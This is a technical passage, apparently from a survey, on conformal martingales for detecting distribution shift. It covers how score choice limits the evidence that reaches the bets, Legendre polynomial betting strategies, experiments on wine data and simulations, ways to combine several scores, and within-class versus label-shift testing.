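The same accounting works for any score. The likelihood ratio of an observation z with score s is a product:

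p₁(z)/p₀(z) = [g₁(s)/g₀(s)] × [p₁(z given s)/p₀(z given s)]

Taking logarithms and averaging over observations from after the change gives the chain rule for KL divergence. The left side becomes the KL divergence of the data. The first factor on the right becomes the KL divergence of the scores, which is the visible part of the shift. The second becomes the hidden part, the average divergence among observations with equal scores. An average of divergences cannot be negative, so the KL divergence of the scores never exceeds that of the data.

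Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove this inequality for conformal p-values and state that it is an equality exactly when any two observations with the same score also have the same likelihood ratio. The score does not have to equal the ratio. At the clinic, if the shares of working-age adults and pensioners had both shrunk by a third, to 33% and 17%, the inequality would be an equality even though the score does not distinguish the two groups.

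Hallberg Szabadváry writes the split with the divergence in the opposite order, as KL(before‖after), and calls its two parts "detectable" and "cryptic". Both versions are correct, because the product formula holds for every observation and its logarithm can be averaged over either the old distribution or the new one. After a change, the gambler bets on new observations, so KL(after‖before) sets her growth rate. KL(before‖after) is the rate at which she would lose money if she placed the bet that is ideal for the new distribution while the data still followed the old one. The two are equal if the mean of a normal score moves and its standard deviation stays the same. If the standard deviation doubles and the mean stays the same, KL(after‖before) is 0.81 nats and KL(before‖after) is only 0.32.

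The split shows that the martingale may detect a shift easily even when little of it is visible. In the example of the forecaster whose inputs and labels have correlation 1/2, the move of the mean to (2, 2) amounts to 2.67 nats per observation in the data. Of these, 2 come from the change in the inputs and 0.40 from the signs of the errors, neither of which affects her score. Only about 0.26 nats remain, a tenth of the total. On the invisible line, nothing reaches the scores, even for the move to (20, 10), which amounts to 200 nats.

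### An example with two features

Suppose each observation consists of two independent features, both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The change raises the mean of the first feature to 1 and leaves everything else the same. The likelihood ratio is exp(x₁ − 0.5), so each observation after the change provides 0.5 nats of evidence on average. How much of this evidence reaches the martingale depends on the score.

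| Score | Change in the score | Growth rate (nats per observation) | Observations until the wealth reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature, x₁ | Mean moves by 1 | 0.5 | About 6 |
| Normalized sum, (x₁ + x₂)/√2 | Mean moves by 0.71 | 0.25 | About 12 |
| Size of the first feature, ignoring its sign | Larger values more common | 0.16 | About 18 |
| Second feature, x₂ | None | 0 | Never, except by luck |

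Using the first feature as the score loses no information about the shift, because that feature determines the likelihood ratio. The normalized sum (x₁ + x₂)/√2 has standard deviation 1, and its mean moves by 0.71. A normal score whose mean moves by m standard deviations yields m²/2 nats, which is 0.25 here. The other 0.25 nats are in the difference (x₁ − x₂)/√2, whose mean also moves by 0.71. The difference is independent of the sum, so the sum contains no information about it. If the second feature is the score, the shift is score-preserving.

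The loss grows quickly with the number of features, so an average over many features is a poor score for detecting a change in one of them. If the score is the normalized sum of 100 independent features and one of them moves by 1, the visible part of the shift is 0.005 nats, and the wealth takes about 600 observations to reach 20.

The counts in the table are rough because they assume that the gambler has a wealth of 1 when the change happens and already knows the new distribution. The number of observations needed also varies by chance. With the first feature as the score, the logarithm of the wealth after six observations averages 3 with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so some runs reach a wealth of 20 at the second or third observation and others take fifteen or more.

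### What the bet discards

A gambler can gain nothing from a shift even when it reaches the scores in full. Suppose the score is normal with mean 0 and its standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2. The ideal bet would gain an average of 0.81 nats per observation, taking the wealth from 1 to 20 in about four observations. New scores are more often extreme in both directions, so the p-values pile up near 0 and near 1. By symmetry their average is still 0.5, so a bet that is linear in the p-value has no expected gain.

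A straight-line bet therefore loses money, as it did on the p-values that alternated between 0.1 and 0.9. With ε = 1, the gambler's log capital falls by 0.08 nats per observation, so her capital halves about every eight observations.

The table compares several bets under this shift and under the earlier one, in which the mean moves by 1. The histogram bet uses the true frequencies of ten equal bins.

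| Bet | Mean moves by 1 | Standard deviation doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal bet | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Histogram with ten bins | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Straight line, 1 + (p − 0.5) | 0.21 | −0.08 |
| Quadratic, 1 + ½(6p² − 6p + 1) | 0.09 | 0.15 |

When the standard deviation doubles, no simple bet comes near the ideal one, because the simple bets gain too little from extreme scores. About 12% of the new scores fall in a region that held 0.2% of the old ones, and the ideal bet multiplies the wealth by at least 18 on each score there. The quadratic bet multiplies it by at most 1.5. The histogram bet multiplies it by at most about 2.6, because its outermost bins together cover a fifth of the old distribution.

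The user can also change the score and keep the straight-line bet. If the score is the absolute value of the observation, extreme values on both sides rank high, the average p-value rises, and the straight line with ε = 1 gains 0.15 nats, as much as the quadratic bet on the original score. But when the mean moves, the unsigned score retains only 0.16 of the 0.5 nats, as the example with two features showed, whereas changing the bet does not alter the visible part of any shift.

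### Betting on higher moments

Hallberg Szabadváry's Legendre Jumpers are a family of martingales that extend the bets to higher degrees. They use the shifted Legendre polynomials, which each average zero over the interval from 0 to 1. The polynomial of degree 1 is 2p − 1, and the one of degree 2 is the 6p² − 6p + 1 of the quadratic bet. The bet is 1 plus ε times one of these polynomials, and the gambler divides her money among five values of ε between −½ and ½. The degree 1 martingale is the Simple Jumper. At degree 2, the gambler uses positive ε to bet on p-values near the two ends and negative ε to bet on p-values near the middle. Bets of degrees 3 and 4 respond to skewness and tail weight, respectively. Jerzy Neyman used the same polynomials in a 1937 test of whether data are uniform.

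Hallberg Szabadváry illustrated the difference with p-values drawn from the beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.3. Its density is high at both ends and its mean is 0.5. Its variance is 0.156, against 0.083 for the uniform distribution (he calls this a decrease, but it is an increase). The wealth declined with degree 1 and grew exponentially with degree 2.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas study an opposite case, in which the p-values gather near the middle with density 0.5 + 3p(1 − p). The ideal bet earns only 0.027 nats per observation, and the straight line p + 0.5 earns nothing. They prove that with this straight line, even alarm procedures that disregard losses from before the change have a delay that grows at least like √γ, where γ is the user's chosen average time to a false alarm, although a delay proportional to log γ is possible. Their density is the Legendre bet of degree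 2 with ε = −½, so the ideal bet is one of the five in a Legendre Jumper of degree 2.

Real shifts usually change several moments at once, so the Product Legendre Jumper multiplies bets of different degrees and keeps an account for every combination of ε values. Four degrees with five values each make 625 accounts, and when the data change, the right account receives only a very small part of the money that the gambler moves between accounts at each step. The Variational Legendre Jumper keeps a separate set of five accounts for each degree, 20 in all, and combines the average ε from each set into one bet. For degrees 1 and 2, its wealth is the product of the wealth of two separate jumpers, so their growth rates add.

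Hallberg Szabadváry tested these martingales on the red and white wines. The score compared a wine's distance to the nearest wine with the same quality rating with its distance to the nearest wine with a different rating. The first 1,599 wines were the starting set, and the martingales processed the other 4,898. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the final wealth, so 39.4 means 10^39.4. The last two columns show the results for Variational Legendre Jumpers.

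| Order of the wines | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degrees 1 and 2 | Degrees 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | −8.4 | −6.1 | −4.4 | −14.6 | −19.1 |
| Red, then white | 39.4 | 10.4 | 1.1 | 49.8 | 49.3 |
| White, then red | 32.4 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 37.7 | 38.3 |
| Original order | 56.2 | 15.8 | 19.9 | 72.0 | 88.9 |

Degree 1 alone provides most of the evidence, so the change from one color to the other mainly moves the average p-value. Hallberg Szabadváry puts the gain from combining three degrees at 30% to 60% on the logarithmic scale, but his figures for the combined martingales give 18% to 59%. The large gain occurs only in the original order, where there may be further structure within each color. In the two orders with a single abrupt change, the third degree adds little or nothing.

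Each added degree also loses capital when the data contain no shift. On the shuffled wines, degree 1 ended at 10^−8.4 and three degrees together at 10^−19.1. A monitor that has run for a long time on stable data would therefore have to win back 19 orders of magnitude instead of 8 before it could raise an alarm, though Hallberg Szabadváry does not regard the difference as substantial. His remedy is the Composite Legendre Jumper, which averages five martingales that move capital between accounts at different speeds. The fastest one redistributes everything at every step and so never bets, which means the composite always keeps at least a fifth of its starting capital. On the original order it reached about 10¹⁰⁰ with three degrees, more than ten orders of magnitude above the version with one fixed speed.

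In a second experiment he measured how quickly the martingales raise an alarm, using the stream of white and then red wines from the test by Vovk and colleagues. The model was a random forest, and the score was the size of its error. Over 3,000 runs, the median number of red wines before an alarm was:

| Alarm threshold | Degree 1 | Degrees 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86 | 83 |
| 10,000 | 125 | 112 |
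| 1,000,000 | 165 | 141 |

Adding the second degree brings the alarm at the usual threshold of 100 only three wines earlier, but it shortens the climb from 100 to 1,000,000 by about a quarter. Judging by the differences between the rows, that climb took about 79 wines with degree 1 and 58 with both degrees. The logarithm of the wealth rises by 9.2 over the climb, or roughly 0.12 and 0.16 nats per wine. At a rate of 0.12, the wealth would have grown from 1 to 100 in about 40 wines, but the median run needed 86. The gambler presumably needed the other wines to win back what she had lost on the 1,100 white ones and to move her money to the right bet.

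## Choosing a score for the shifts one expects

Most users take their score from a model they already use for prediction. In the wine experiment, the score was the size of a random forest's error. Such a score shows whether the predictions have become worse, but it may respond weakly or not at all to the shift itself. A user who has some idea of which shifts to expect can usually choose a better score.

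### Prediction and detection need different scores

A score that works well for prediction can fail to detect a shift, because prediction compares candidate labels for one input, while detection compares observations from before and after a change. For example, the forecaster whose inputs and labels have correlation 1/2 uses the conditional density of the label as her score. This score gives the tightest prediction intervals, but it cannot detect the move of the mean from (0, 0) to (20, 10).

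For that move, the ratio of the new density to the old one is exp(20x − 200), which depends only on the input, so ranking observations by x detects the shift as well as any score can. But x is useless as a prediction score because it is the same for every candidate label. For the move to (2, 2), the ratio increases with x + y, but a prediction set that excludes the highest 5% of x + y values contains every label below about 2.85 − x, however low.

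In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry calls the conditional density the "predictive oracle" and the likelihood ratio the "detection oracle", where an oracle is a rule that uses information nobody has in practice. He concludes that people who monitor safety-critical systems should separate the goals of prediction and diagnosis.

### The conformal Neyman–Pearson lemma

The Neyman–Pearson lemma covers tests that decide which of two known distributions an observation came from. If a test may wrongly flag only a fixed share of observations from the first distribution, it catches the most observations from the second by flagging those with the highest likelihood ratio of the second to the first. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) proved a version for conformal p-values in *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values*.

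Suppose the data have density r before a change and q after it. Among all fixed scores, the likelihood ratio q(z)/r(z) maximizes the expected p-value of an observation from after the change, as well as the probability that this p-value exceeds any chosen cut-off. Any increasing function of the ratio does equally well because it ranks the observations in the same order.

The expected p-value is roughly the probability that the new observation scores higher than a reference observation, averaged over the reference set. If the reference observation also comes from after the change, this probability is 1/2 whichever score is used. If it comes from before the change, the probability depends on the score, and the likelihood ratio maximizes it. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that the likelihood ratio detects the largest share of post-change observations at every false positive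 rate. Averaging that share over all false positive rates gives the probability that a post-change observation scores higher than a pre-change one.

When a normal mean moves from 0 to 1, the likelihood ratio increases with z, so using z as the score ranks observations in the same order. A new observation then outranks an old one with probability 0.76, compared with 0.64 if the score is the absolute value of z. If half of the reference set already comes from after the change, these probabilities fall to 0.63 and 0.57.

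The lemma is about a single p-value, but a gambler bets on many. For her, the likelihood ratio preserves all of the KL divergence. It also simplifies the betting, because high ratios are by definition more common after the change. The density of the p-values therefore increases over the interval from 0 to 1, and she needs to consider only bets that favor high p-values.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas give a parallel result for e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 under the hypothesis, like the gambler's wealth at a fixed time. When n observations come from r and one more comes from q, the e-value with the highest expected logarithm is the last observation's likelihood ratio, q/r, divided by the average ratio over all n + 1 observations. If the last observation has ratio 3 and the average is 1.2, the e-value is 2.5.

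In *Conformal changepoint localization*, Hore and Ramdas (2026) prove another conformal Neyman–Pearson lemma, this time for locating a change after monitoring has ended. Given a complete record with one change, they find a set of positions that contains the change with, say, 95% probability. For each candidate position, they shuffle the data before and after it separately, then compare the score of the actual order with the scores of the shuffled orders. The lemma gives the optimal score for this comparison, but computing that score again requires knowing the distributions before and after the change.

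In monitoring, the user can estimate r from past data, but not q, because the shift has not happened yet. The likelihood ratio also differs from shift to shift. It depends only on the inputs for a pure covariate shift, only on the label for a label shift, and only on the label's probability given the input for a concept shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged. A score that is ideal for one of these shifts can therefore miss another.

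### Substitutes for the likelihood ratio

A user who can describe the shift they expect can replace q with a guess. Volkhonskiy and colleagues average the density after the change over a range of possible parameters and divide by the density estimated from a training set. In their experiments, the data are normal with standard deviation 1, and they guess that the new mean follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The score is then the density of a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 2, divided by the old density.

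If the old mean is 0, this score is an increasing function of |z + 1|. It retains about 0.47 of the 0.5 nats per observation when the mean moves to 1, but only about 0.13 when the mean moves to −1. Guessing the wrong direction can therefore be worse than not guessing and using |z|, which retains 0.16 in either direction. The scores also become lower after a move to −1, so a gambler who bets only on high ranks loses money.

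For images or text, a classifier can replace the densities. Dandapanthula and Ramdas use the ratio of two class probabilities from a pretrained classifier as the score. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class B divided by that of class A equals the likelihood ratio of the two classes times a constant, which does not affect the ranking. A user who worries that one kind of image will replace another can therefore rank images by this ratio, provided the classifier's probabilities are reasonably accurate.

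A user with no guess about the shift can score how unusual each observation is. If the new data were spread uniformly, the likelihood ratio would be proportional to 1/r(z), where r is the density of the old data, so the rarest observations would rank highest. The distance to the nearest neighbors in the training set gives roughly this ranking, because neighbors are farther away where data are rare. Such a score responds strongly when new data fall outside the old range, but weakly or not at all when they move between regions where the old data were equally dense.

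The distance from the mean is a simpler score than the distance to the nearest neighbors, but it assumes that the old data form one cluster. If they form two, around −5 and 5, an observation at 0 gets the lowest score, even though it is farther from its neighbors than any other observation is.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an observation is from the mean, allowing for the spread and correlation of the variables. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests it for the forecaster because it responds to shifts in the mean that her own score misses. When the mean moves to (2, 2), the distance retains about 1.5 of the 2.67 nats per observation, while the conditional density retains 0.26. It can also miss shifts, because observations in opposite directions from the mean can have the same distance.

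### Signed and absolute residuals

For a model that predicts a number, the residual is the true value minus the prediction. The user can monitor the residual itself or its absolute value. Suppose the residuals are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 until the model becomes biased and their mean moves to b.

The signed residual is normally distributed, and the shift moves its mean by b standard deviations. The likelihood ratio of a signed residual e, measured in standard deviations, is exp(be − b²/2). Its expected logarithm after the shift is b²/2 nats per observation.

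With the absolute residual, e and −e have the same score, so the score's likelihood ratio is the average of theirs, exp(−b²/2)·cosh(be). For small b this is about 1 + (b²/2)(e² − 1), because the terms linear in e cancel. When a likelihood ratio is close to 1, the growth rate is about half the average squared difference from 1. The average square of e² − 1 is 2, so the growth rate is about ½ · (b⁴/4) · 2 = b⁴/4.

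| Bias b | Signed residual (nats) | Absolute residual (nats) | Observations to reach 20, signed | Observations to reach 20, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.0009 | About 96 | About 3,200 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.014 | About 24 | About 220 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | About 6 | About 18 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.37 | About 2 | About 2 |

The counts assume ideal bets and a starting wealth of 1. When a small bias is halved, detection takes four times as long with signed residuals and sixteen times as long with absolute ones. When the bias is large, the two scores take almost equally long, because nearly all the residuals have the same sign.

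If only the spread of the residuals changes, the absolute and signed residuals both keep the information about the change, but the signed residual needs a bet such as the quadratic one to detect it. A user who expects a change in either the mean or the spread can monitor signed residuals and combine bets of degrees 1 and 2.

The absolute residual still suits a user who wants an alarm only when symmetric prediction intervals fail, because the size of the error determines whether an interval contains the label.

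### A comparison of scores in simulation

In 2017, Volkhonskiy and colleagues tested two of these scores, the ratio against the guessed alternative and the average distance to the 7 nearest neighbors in a training set of 200 observations. They drew observations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and moved the mean to 1, 1.5 or 2 at observation 100 or 200.

They combined both scores with four kinds of bet and reset the logarithm of the wealth to zero whenever it became negative, so that losses before the change didn't have to be won back. The guarantee from Ville's inequality no longer holds with this reset, so they used simulations to compare detectors at the same probability of a false alarm before the change.

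The other detectors used CUSUM, a classical procedure that raises an alarm when a change at some time would make the data much more probable than no change would. One version used the exact distributions before and after the change. Another assumed only that the data were normal with standard deviation 1, and used a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each of the two means. The table gives the average number of observations between the change and the alarm, for a change at observation 200 and a 5% probability of a false alarm.

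| New mean | Guessed likelihood ratio | 7 nearest neighbors | CUSUM, partial knowledge | CUSUM, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 28.7 | 37.8 | 6.2 |
| 1.5 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 14.6 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 2.3 |

For a mean of 1, the neighbor distance takes twice as long as the guessed ratio to detect the shift, and for a mean of 2 it takes only about a quarter longer. This agrees with the table of residuals, because in one dimension the distance to the neighbors behaves much like an absolute value.

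Both conformal detectors were faster than the CUSUM with partial knowledge. When the mean changed to 1 at observation 100, the conformal detectors needed 15.2 and 34.4 observations to detect the change, and the partially informed CUSUM needed 61.6. This is surprising for methods that assume less, but the conformal detectors used information about the new mean. The guessed alternative centered on 1, and the bet came from p-values in an example stream whose mean also moved to 1. The partially informed CUSUM expected a new mean around 0 and did not know the direction of the change. Volkhonskiy and colleagues also tried giving it the 200 training observations, with practically the same results, so the training set does not seem to explain the difference.

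The choice of bet mattered more than the choice of score. These are the delays for a mean of 1, with the change at observation 200:

| Bet | Guessed likelihood ratio | 7 nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step favoring high scores | 13.2 | 31.3 |
| Density estimated from an example with a change | 14.1 | 28.7 |
| Density estimated from the last 100 p-values | 30.1 | 54.1 |
| Fixed average of many power functions | 151.6 | 244.7 |

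The two fastest bets assume that the new observations will rank high, as they did in every simulation. The density estimated from the last 100 p-values does not assume this and took about twice as long.

In a separate test, Volkhonskiy and colleagues used the distance from the mean as the score and found that the online version was almost exactly as fast as the inductive one. All of these simulations use one numerical variable whose mean increases, so they don't show how the scores would rank for images, many variables or other kinds of change.

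### Learning a score from the stream

When a complete record is available, a statistician can estimate both densities from the data. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 1,000 normal observations whose mean moved from −1 to 1 after observation 400. Their 95% set for the time of change ran from 359 to 435 with the true likelihood ratio, and from 324 to 424, about a third wider, with estimated densities. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values*, prove that as the record grows, the expected p-value under such an estimated score approaches the one under the true ratio.

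A monitor has no data from after the change until the change happens, so it has to learn while the stream runs. The procedure that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas published in September 2026 does this with the ranks alone, by moving the most common ones to the top. Starting from the ordinary p-values of a fixed score, it processes each observation as follows:

1. Take the histogram of the p-values in the last completed block.
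2. At observation t, there are t possible places for the new score. Give each place the height of the histogram bin it belongs to.
3. Reorder the places from the lowest height to the highest, keeping the original order among ties.
4. Compute the p-value of the new observation, move it to the new position of its place, and bet on the result.

Suppose the standard deviation of a normal score has doubled, so that the last histogram has four bins with heights 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The next observation is the eighth, so there are eight places. Places 1, 2, 7 and 8 have height 1.5, and places 3 to 6 have height 0.5. In the new order, places 3 to 6 become places 1 to 4, places 1 and 2 become places 5 and 6, and places 7 and 8 do not move.

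A p-value of 0.1 is in place 1 of eight, so it moves up four places to 0.6. A p-value of 0.45 is in place 4, so it moves down two places to 0.2. Extreme observations on both sides now have p-values in the upper half, and the straight line 1 + (p − 0.5) gains about 0.08 nats per observation, whereas it lost 0.08 on the original p-values.

The reordering keeps the p-values uniform. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the t places, whatever the earlier p-values were, and reordering the places in advance does not change that. The reordered p-values contain the same information as the original ones, since anyone who has the earlier p-values can reverse each step.

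Bhattacharyya and Ramdas bet on the reordered p-values by dividing the gambler's money among a fixed list of increasing functions. These functions determine the size of the bet, so noise in the histogram affects only how the p-values are reordered.

The procedure can't recover information that the original score discards, so that score should preserve as much information as possible. This favors the signed residual over the absolute one.

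### Why past observations cannot train the score freely

A score trained on all the past observations can cause false alarms, even though the new observation plays no part in the training. In an example from Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, the score is 0 for any value that has already occurred in the stream and 1 for any other value. Suppose the data are continuous and their distribution never changes. No value occurs twice, so every past observation scores 0 and the new one scores 1. The new one therefore always ranks highest, and at observation 100 its p-value is at least 0.99. A gambler who bets on the straight line 1 + (p − 0.5) typically has over 20 times the starting capital by about the eleventh observation.

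The score is fitted to the past observations, so it treats them differently from the new one. Flexible models do this too, to a lesser degree. A neural network that has partly memorized its training data makes smaller errors on those data than on new data. If the training data serve as the reference set, the new errors rank high and the wealth grows even when there is no shift.

The density estimates for complete records have a similar problem. The newest observation always belongs to the group after the estimated change, so the density estimate for that group has a bump at the newest observation. That observation would then tend to rank high even under exchangeability, so a conformal martingale can't use this estimated density ratio without modification.

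Inductive martingales avoid the problem by leaving the training data out of the reference set. Online martingales avoid it by including the new observation in training and treating it the same as the old ones. The learned reordering avoids it by using past p-values instead of the observations that produced them.

### Using several scores

A user worried about more than one kind of shift can combine several measurements into one score. Hallberg Szabadváry reports that a weighted average of the conditional density and a score based on the Mahalanobis distance detects the move to (20, 10). This requires only one martingale and no correction. But the combined score can still miss a shift that raises one part of the average and lowers the other, since the total may not change. Parts that do not respond to the shift also add noise.

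The user can instead run a separate martingale for each score and divide the permitted false-alarm probability among them (a Bonferroni correction). With two scores and a total of 5%, the alarm threshold for each martingale is 40 instead of 20. This works however strongly the scores depend on each other, because the probability that at least one martingale raises a false alarm is at most the sum of their individual false-alarm probabilities.

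Hallberg Szabadváry warns that the stricter thresholds may reduce the ability to detect subtle changes. The added delay is usually small compared with the delay from a bad score. Doubling the threshold requires another 0.69 nats. For a bias of 0.5, the signed residual takes about 30 observations to reach a threshold of 40, instead of 24 to reach 20, whereas monitoring only the absolute residual would take about 220. Monitoring ten scores instead of one requires another 2.3 nats, or 23 observations at a growth rate of 0.1 nats per observation. The false-alarm probability need not be divided equally, so the most likely shift can have 4% and a less likely one 1%.

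Averaging the wealth of several martingales is valid when they bet on the same p-values, and many betting strategies work this way. With two martingales, the average reaches 20 no later than when one of them reaches 40, and sooner if both grow. Averaging can be invalid when the martingales use different scores, because each is fair only given its own past p-values, not necessarily given those of the others.

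Suppose one gambler bets on signed residuals and another on absolute ones, and the residuals are symmetric around zero and exchangeable. If the second residual is greater than the first but smaller in absolute value, the first must be negative.

The third signed residual is now the lowest of the three only if it is both the largest in size, which has probability 1/3, and negative, which has probability 1/2. It is therefore the lowest with probability 1/6 instead of 1/3, and by symmetry the highest with probability 1/2. Someone who sees both sets of p-values knows that the bet 1 + (p − 0.5) on the signed residual will multiply the wealth by 1.11 on average in this round. Other patterns make the same bet unfavorable. A stopping rule that looks at both gamblers can exploit such patterns, so Ville's inequality no longer applies to the average of their wealth.

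A filtration is the information available at each moment. In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024), Choe and Ramdas show how to correct each process before averaging. Let m be the highest wealth that one martingale has reached so far. By Ville's inequality, 1/m is a valid p-value, since the probability that it ever falls to 5% or below is at most 5%. This bound covers the whole path, so it holds whatever else an observer knows.

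The next step converts 1/m back into evidence with a decreasing function that averages 1 between 0 and 1. For example, the function 0.1·p^(−0.9) turns a maximum of m into 0.1·m^0.9. Since m never falls, the adjusted value at any stopping time is at most the eventual adjusted value, which averages at most 1. Adjusted values from different martingales can therefore be averaged without breaking this bound.

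The adjustment greatly reduces a martingale's value. With this function, a single martingale has to reach about 360 before its adjusted value is 20. If there are two martingales and only one responds to the shift, it has to reach about 780, compared with 40 when the user divides the error budget. Choe and Ramdas argue that some such reduction is necessary, in a sense they make precise. For a plain alarm, dividing the budget is nearly always better. The adjusted average is more useful to someone who wants a single running measure of the evidence from all the scores and the freedom to stop for any reason.

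A gambler could also bet on the p-values of all the scores jointly, and so use changes in how they depend on one another. This is difficult because exchangeability fixes the distribution of each p-value but not the dependence between them. The signed and absolute residuals of an observation, for example, are dependent even without a shift, and the form of the dependence varies with the data. Hallberg Szabadváry leaves such joint tests to future research.

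## Telling a change in class frequencies from a change within classes

An alarm from an ordinary conformal martingale doesn't show which kind of shift caused it, although the right response depends on the kind of shift. After a label shift, such as a flu epidemic, a clinic can keep its diagnostic model and correct the disease frequencies that the model assumes. After a within-class shift, such as a new strain with different symptoms, the clinic has to update the model with data from new patients.

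Vovk worries most about within-class shift because it invalidates ROC analysis, a standard way of choosing the cut-off at which a classifier flags a case. ROC analysis compares the share of sick patients that the classifier flags at a given cut-off with the share of healthy patients that it flags by mistake. A label shift leaves both shares unchanged, but a within-class shift usually doesn't. He therefore built one martingale that responds only to changes within classes and another that responds to the labels.

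### Ranking within a class

To test for within-class shift, the computer compares the new score only with earlier scores that have the same label. If y_i is the label of observation i, the within-class p-value is

p_n = ( #{i ≤ n : y_i = y_n, s_i < s_n} + θ_n · #{i ≤ n : y_i = y_n, s_i = s_n} ) / #{i ≤ n : y_i = y_n}

Suppose the score is body temperature. Two earlier patients had flu and temperatures of 39.1 and 38.6 degrees, and three had colds and temperatures of 37.0, 37.2 and 36.9. The new patient has a cold and a temperature of 37.4, and θ is 0.5. The new temperature is the fourth lowest of all six, so the ordinary p-value is 3.5/6, or about 0.58. It is the highest of the four from patients with colds, so the within-class p-value is 3.5/4, or about 0.88. The gambler bets on the within-class p-values as usual, and her wealth is called a label-conditional conformal martingale.

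These p-values are uniform and independent under a weaker condition than exchangeability, which Vovk calls label-conditional exchangeability. Under this condition, swapping two observations with the same label does not change the probability of the sequence, but the labels may come in any order. His example is handwritten text, where each observation is the image of one character and the label is the character. The labels are far from exchangeable, since in English "q" is almost always followed by "u". But the instances of "a" may well be exchangeable among themselves, even for a reader who knows the full text.

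To see why the order of the labels does not matter, suppose that the score function is fixed and that we know the whole text and the images of every character except the a's. The images of the a's are still equally likely to come in any order, so by the theorem about exchangeable data their p-values are independent and uniform. This is true whatever the other images look like, so the p-values of the a's are also independent of those of the other characters. Given the text, the order in which these separate sequences interleave is fixed, so the combined sequence of p-values is also independent and uniform. Vovk states the same result for scores recomputed at each step.

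A label shift therefore cannot make this martingale grow, except by chance. A within-class shift can, if it changes the distribution of the scores in at least one class. The choice of score matters as much as before, because a shift within a class can still leave the distribution of its scores unchanged. Majumdar's score, for example, is the distance to the nearest earlier observation with the same label.

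Prediction sets built from within-class p-values at the 5% level miss the true label 5% of the time in every class, so a change in class frequencies does not raise the error rate. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) found in simulations that these sets are larger than ordinary ones when class frequencies do not change. A user who accepts larger sets does not need an alarm about label shift, and the within-class martingale is the natural monitor for these sets.

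### Bets that depend on the label

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) cites a stronger result from the textbook theory. Each within-class p-value is uniform even given the current label and all earlier p-values and labels. The gambler may therefore look at the current label before she bets.

This can make detection much faster. In the simplified clinic, 20% of patients have flu, and fever occurs in 80% of flu cases and 10% of colds. The score is 1 for fever and 0 otherwise. If a new strain lowers the fever rate in flu to 40%, the share of flu patients without fever rises from 20% to 60%. Flu patients' p-values then have density 3 on the lowest fifth of the interval and 0.5 on the rest.

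A gambler who bets these densities on flu patients and nothing on the others gains 0.38 nats per flu patient, or 0.076 nats averaged over all patients. Without the labels, she has to bet on a mixture in which four patients out of five have uniform p-values. The mixture has density 1.4 on the lowest fifth and 0.9 elsewhere, so her best growth rate is 0.018 nats per patient. She then needs about 160 patients to grow her capital from 1 to 20, compared with about 40 when she has the labels.

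### A score that uses only the labels

To test the labels alone, Vovk gives every observation with the same label the same score. The simplest way is to fix a number for each class, such as 0 for a cold and 1 for flu. Patients with the same disease then tie, and the new p-value falls at random within a segment of the interval from 0 to 1 that is as wide as that disease's share of the patients so far. If two of the first ten patients have flu and the tenth is one of them, the tenth p-value lies between 0.8 and 1. When flu becomes more common, more p-values fall in this top segment.

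A straight-line bet can miss a change in class frequencies because of the order in which the classes are numbered. Suppose colds, flu and Covid-19 have the scores 0, 1 and 2 and make up 25%, 50% and 25% of patients. If the shares change to 12.5%, 75% and 12.5%, more p-values fall in the middle of the interval from 0 to 1, but their average is still 0.5, so the bet earns nothing. A straight-line bet with a different numbering would detect the change, as would a bet with steps.

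Vovk uses the images to order the classes. He computes an ordinary score for every image and gives each class the average or median of its scores. The images then affect the p-values only through the order of the classes.

### Zeros and ones whose frequency changes

*Conformal testing in a binary model situation* (Vovk, 2021) studies label shift in its simplest form, using 10,000 independent labels, each 0 or 1. The frequency of ones is 0.1 among the first 5,000 labels and 0.4 among the rest, and the label itself is the score. Ramdas and colleagues had used the same set-up to test their e-process, although they designed that e-process for dependent binary data.

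| Method | Final value |
|---|---|
| E-process of Ramdas and colleagues | 2.3 × 10²¹ |
| Simple Jumper | 4.7 × 10⁹⁴ |
| Sleeper/Stayer | 2.8 × 10¹⁹⁷ |
| Sleeper/Drifter | 4.6 × 10²⁵⁷ |
| Benchmark | 7.6 × 10²⁶⁸ |

The benchmark is the probability of the data under the true process, divided by the highest probability that any constant frequency would give them. Computing it requires knowing both frequencies and the time of the change, so Vovk treats it as an indication of the best attainable result.

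All of these methods give overwhelming evidence, but the amount depends heavily on the bet. Just after the change, ones have p-values in the top tenth of the interval, and 40% of the new labels are ones, so the density of the p-values is 4 in the top tenth and 2/3 elsewhere. The ideal bet gains 0.31 nats per label. A linear bet, which multiplies the wealth by at most 1.5 per label, gains only about 0.09.

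Sleeper/Stayer bets with step functions instead. The gambler starts with all her money in a "sleeping" account that never bets, and in each round she spreads 0.1% of what is left there across 81 active accounts. Each active account assumes that a share b of the p-values will fall in a particular part of [0, 1] with width a. The account with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4 quadruples its money when a p-value falls in its part and loses a third of it otherwise.

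The true border between zeros and ones moves after the change, because ones rise from 10% of the stream at observation 5,000 to about 25% at the end. The accounts in Sleeper/Drifter shift their borders to follow it. Both strategies choose from frequencies of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. This list includes the true frequencies, so the test suits both strategies well. In a smaller test, with 100 labels at frequency 0.2 and then 1,000 at 0.5, the Simple Jumper did better relative to the other two.

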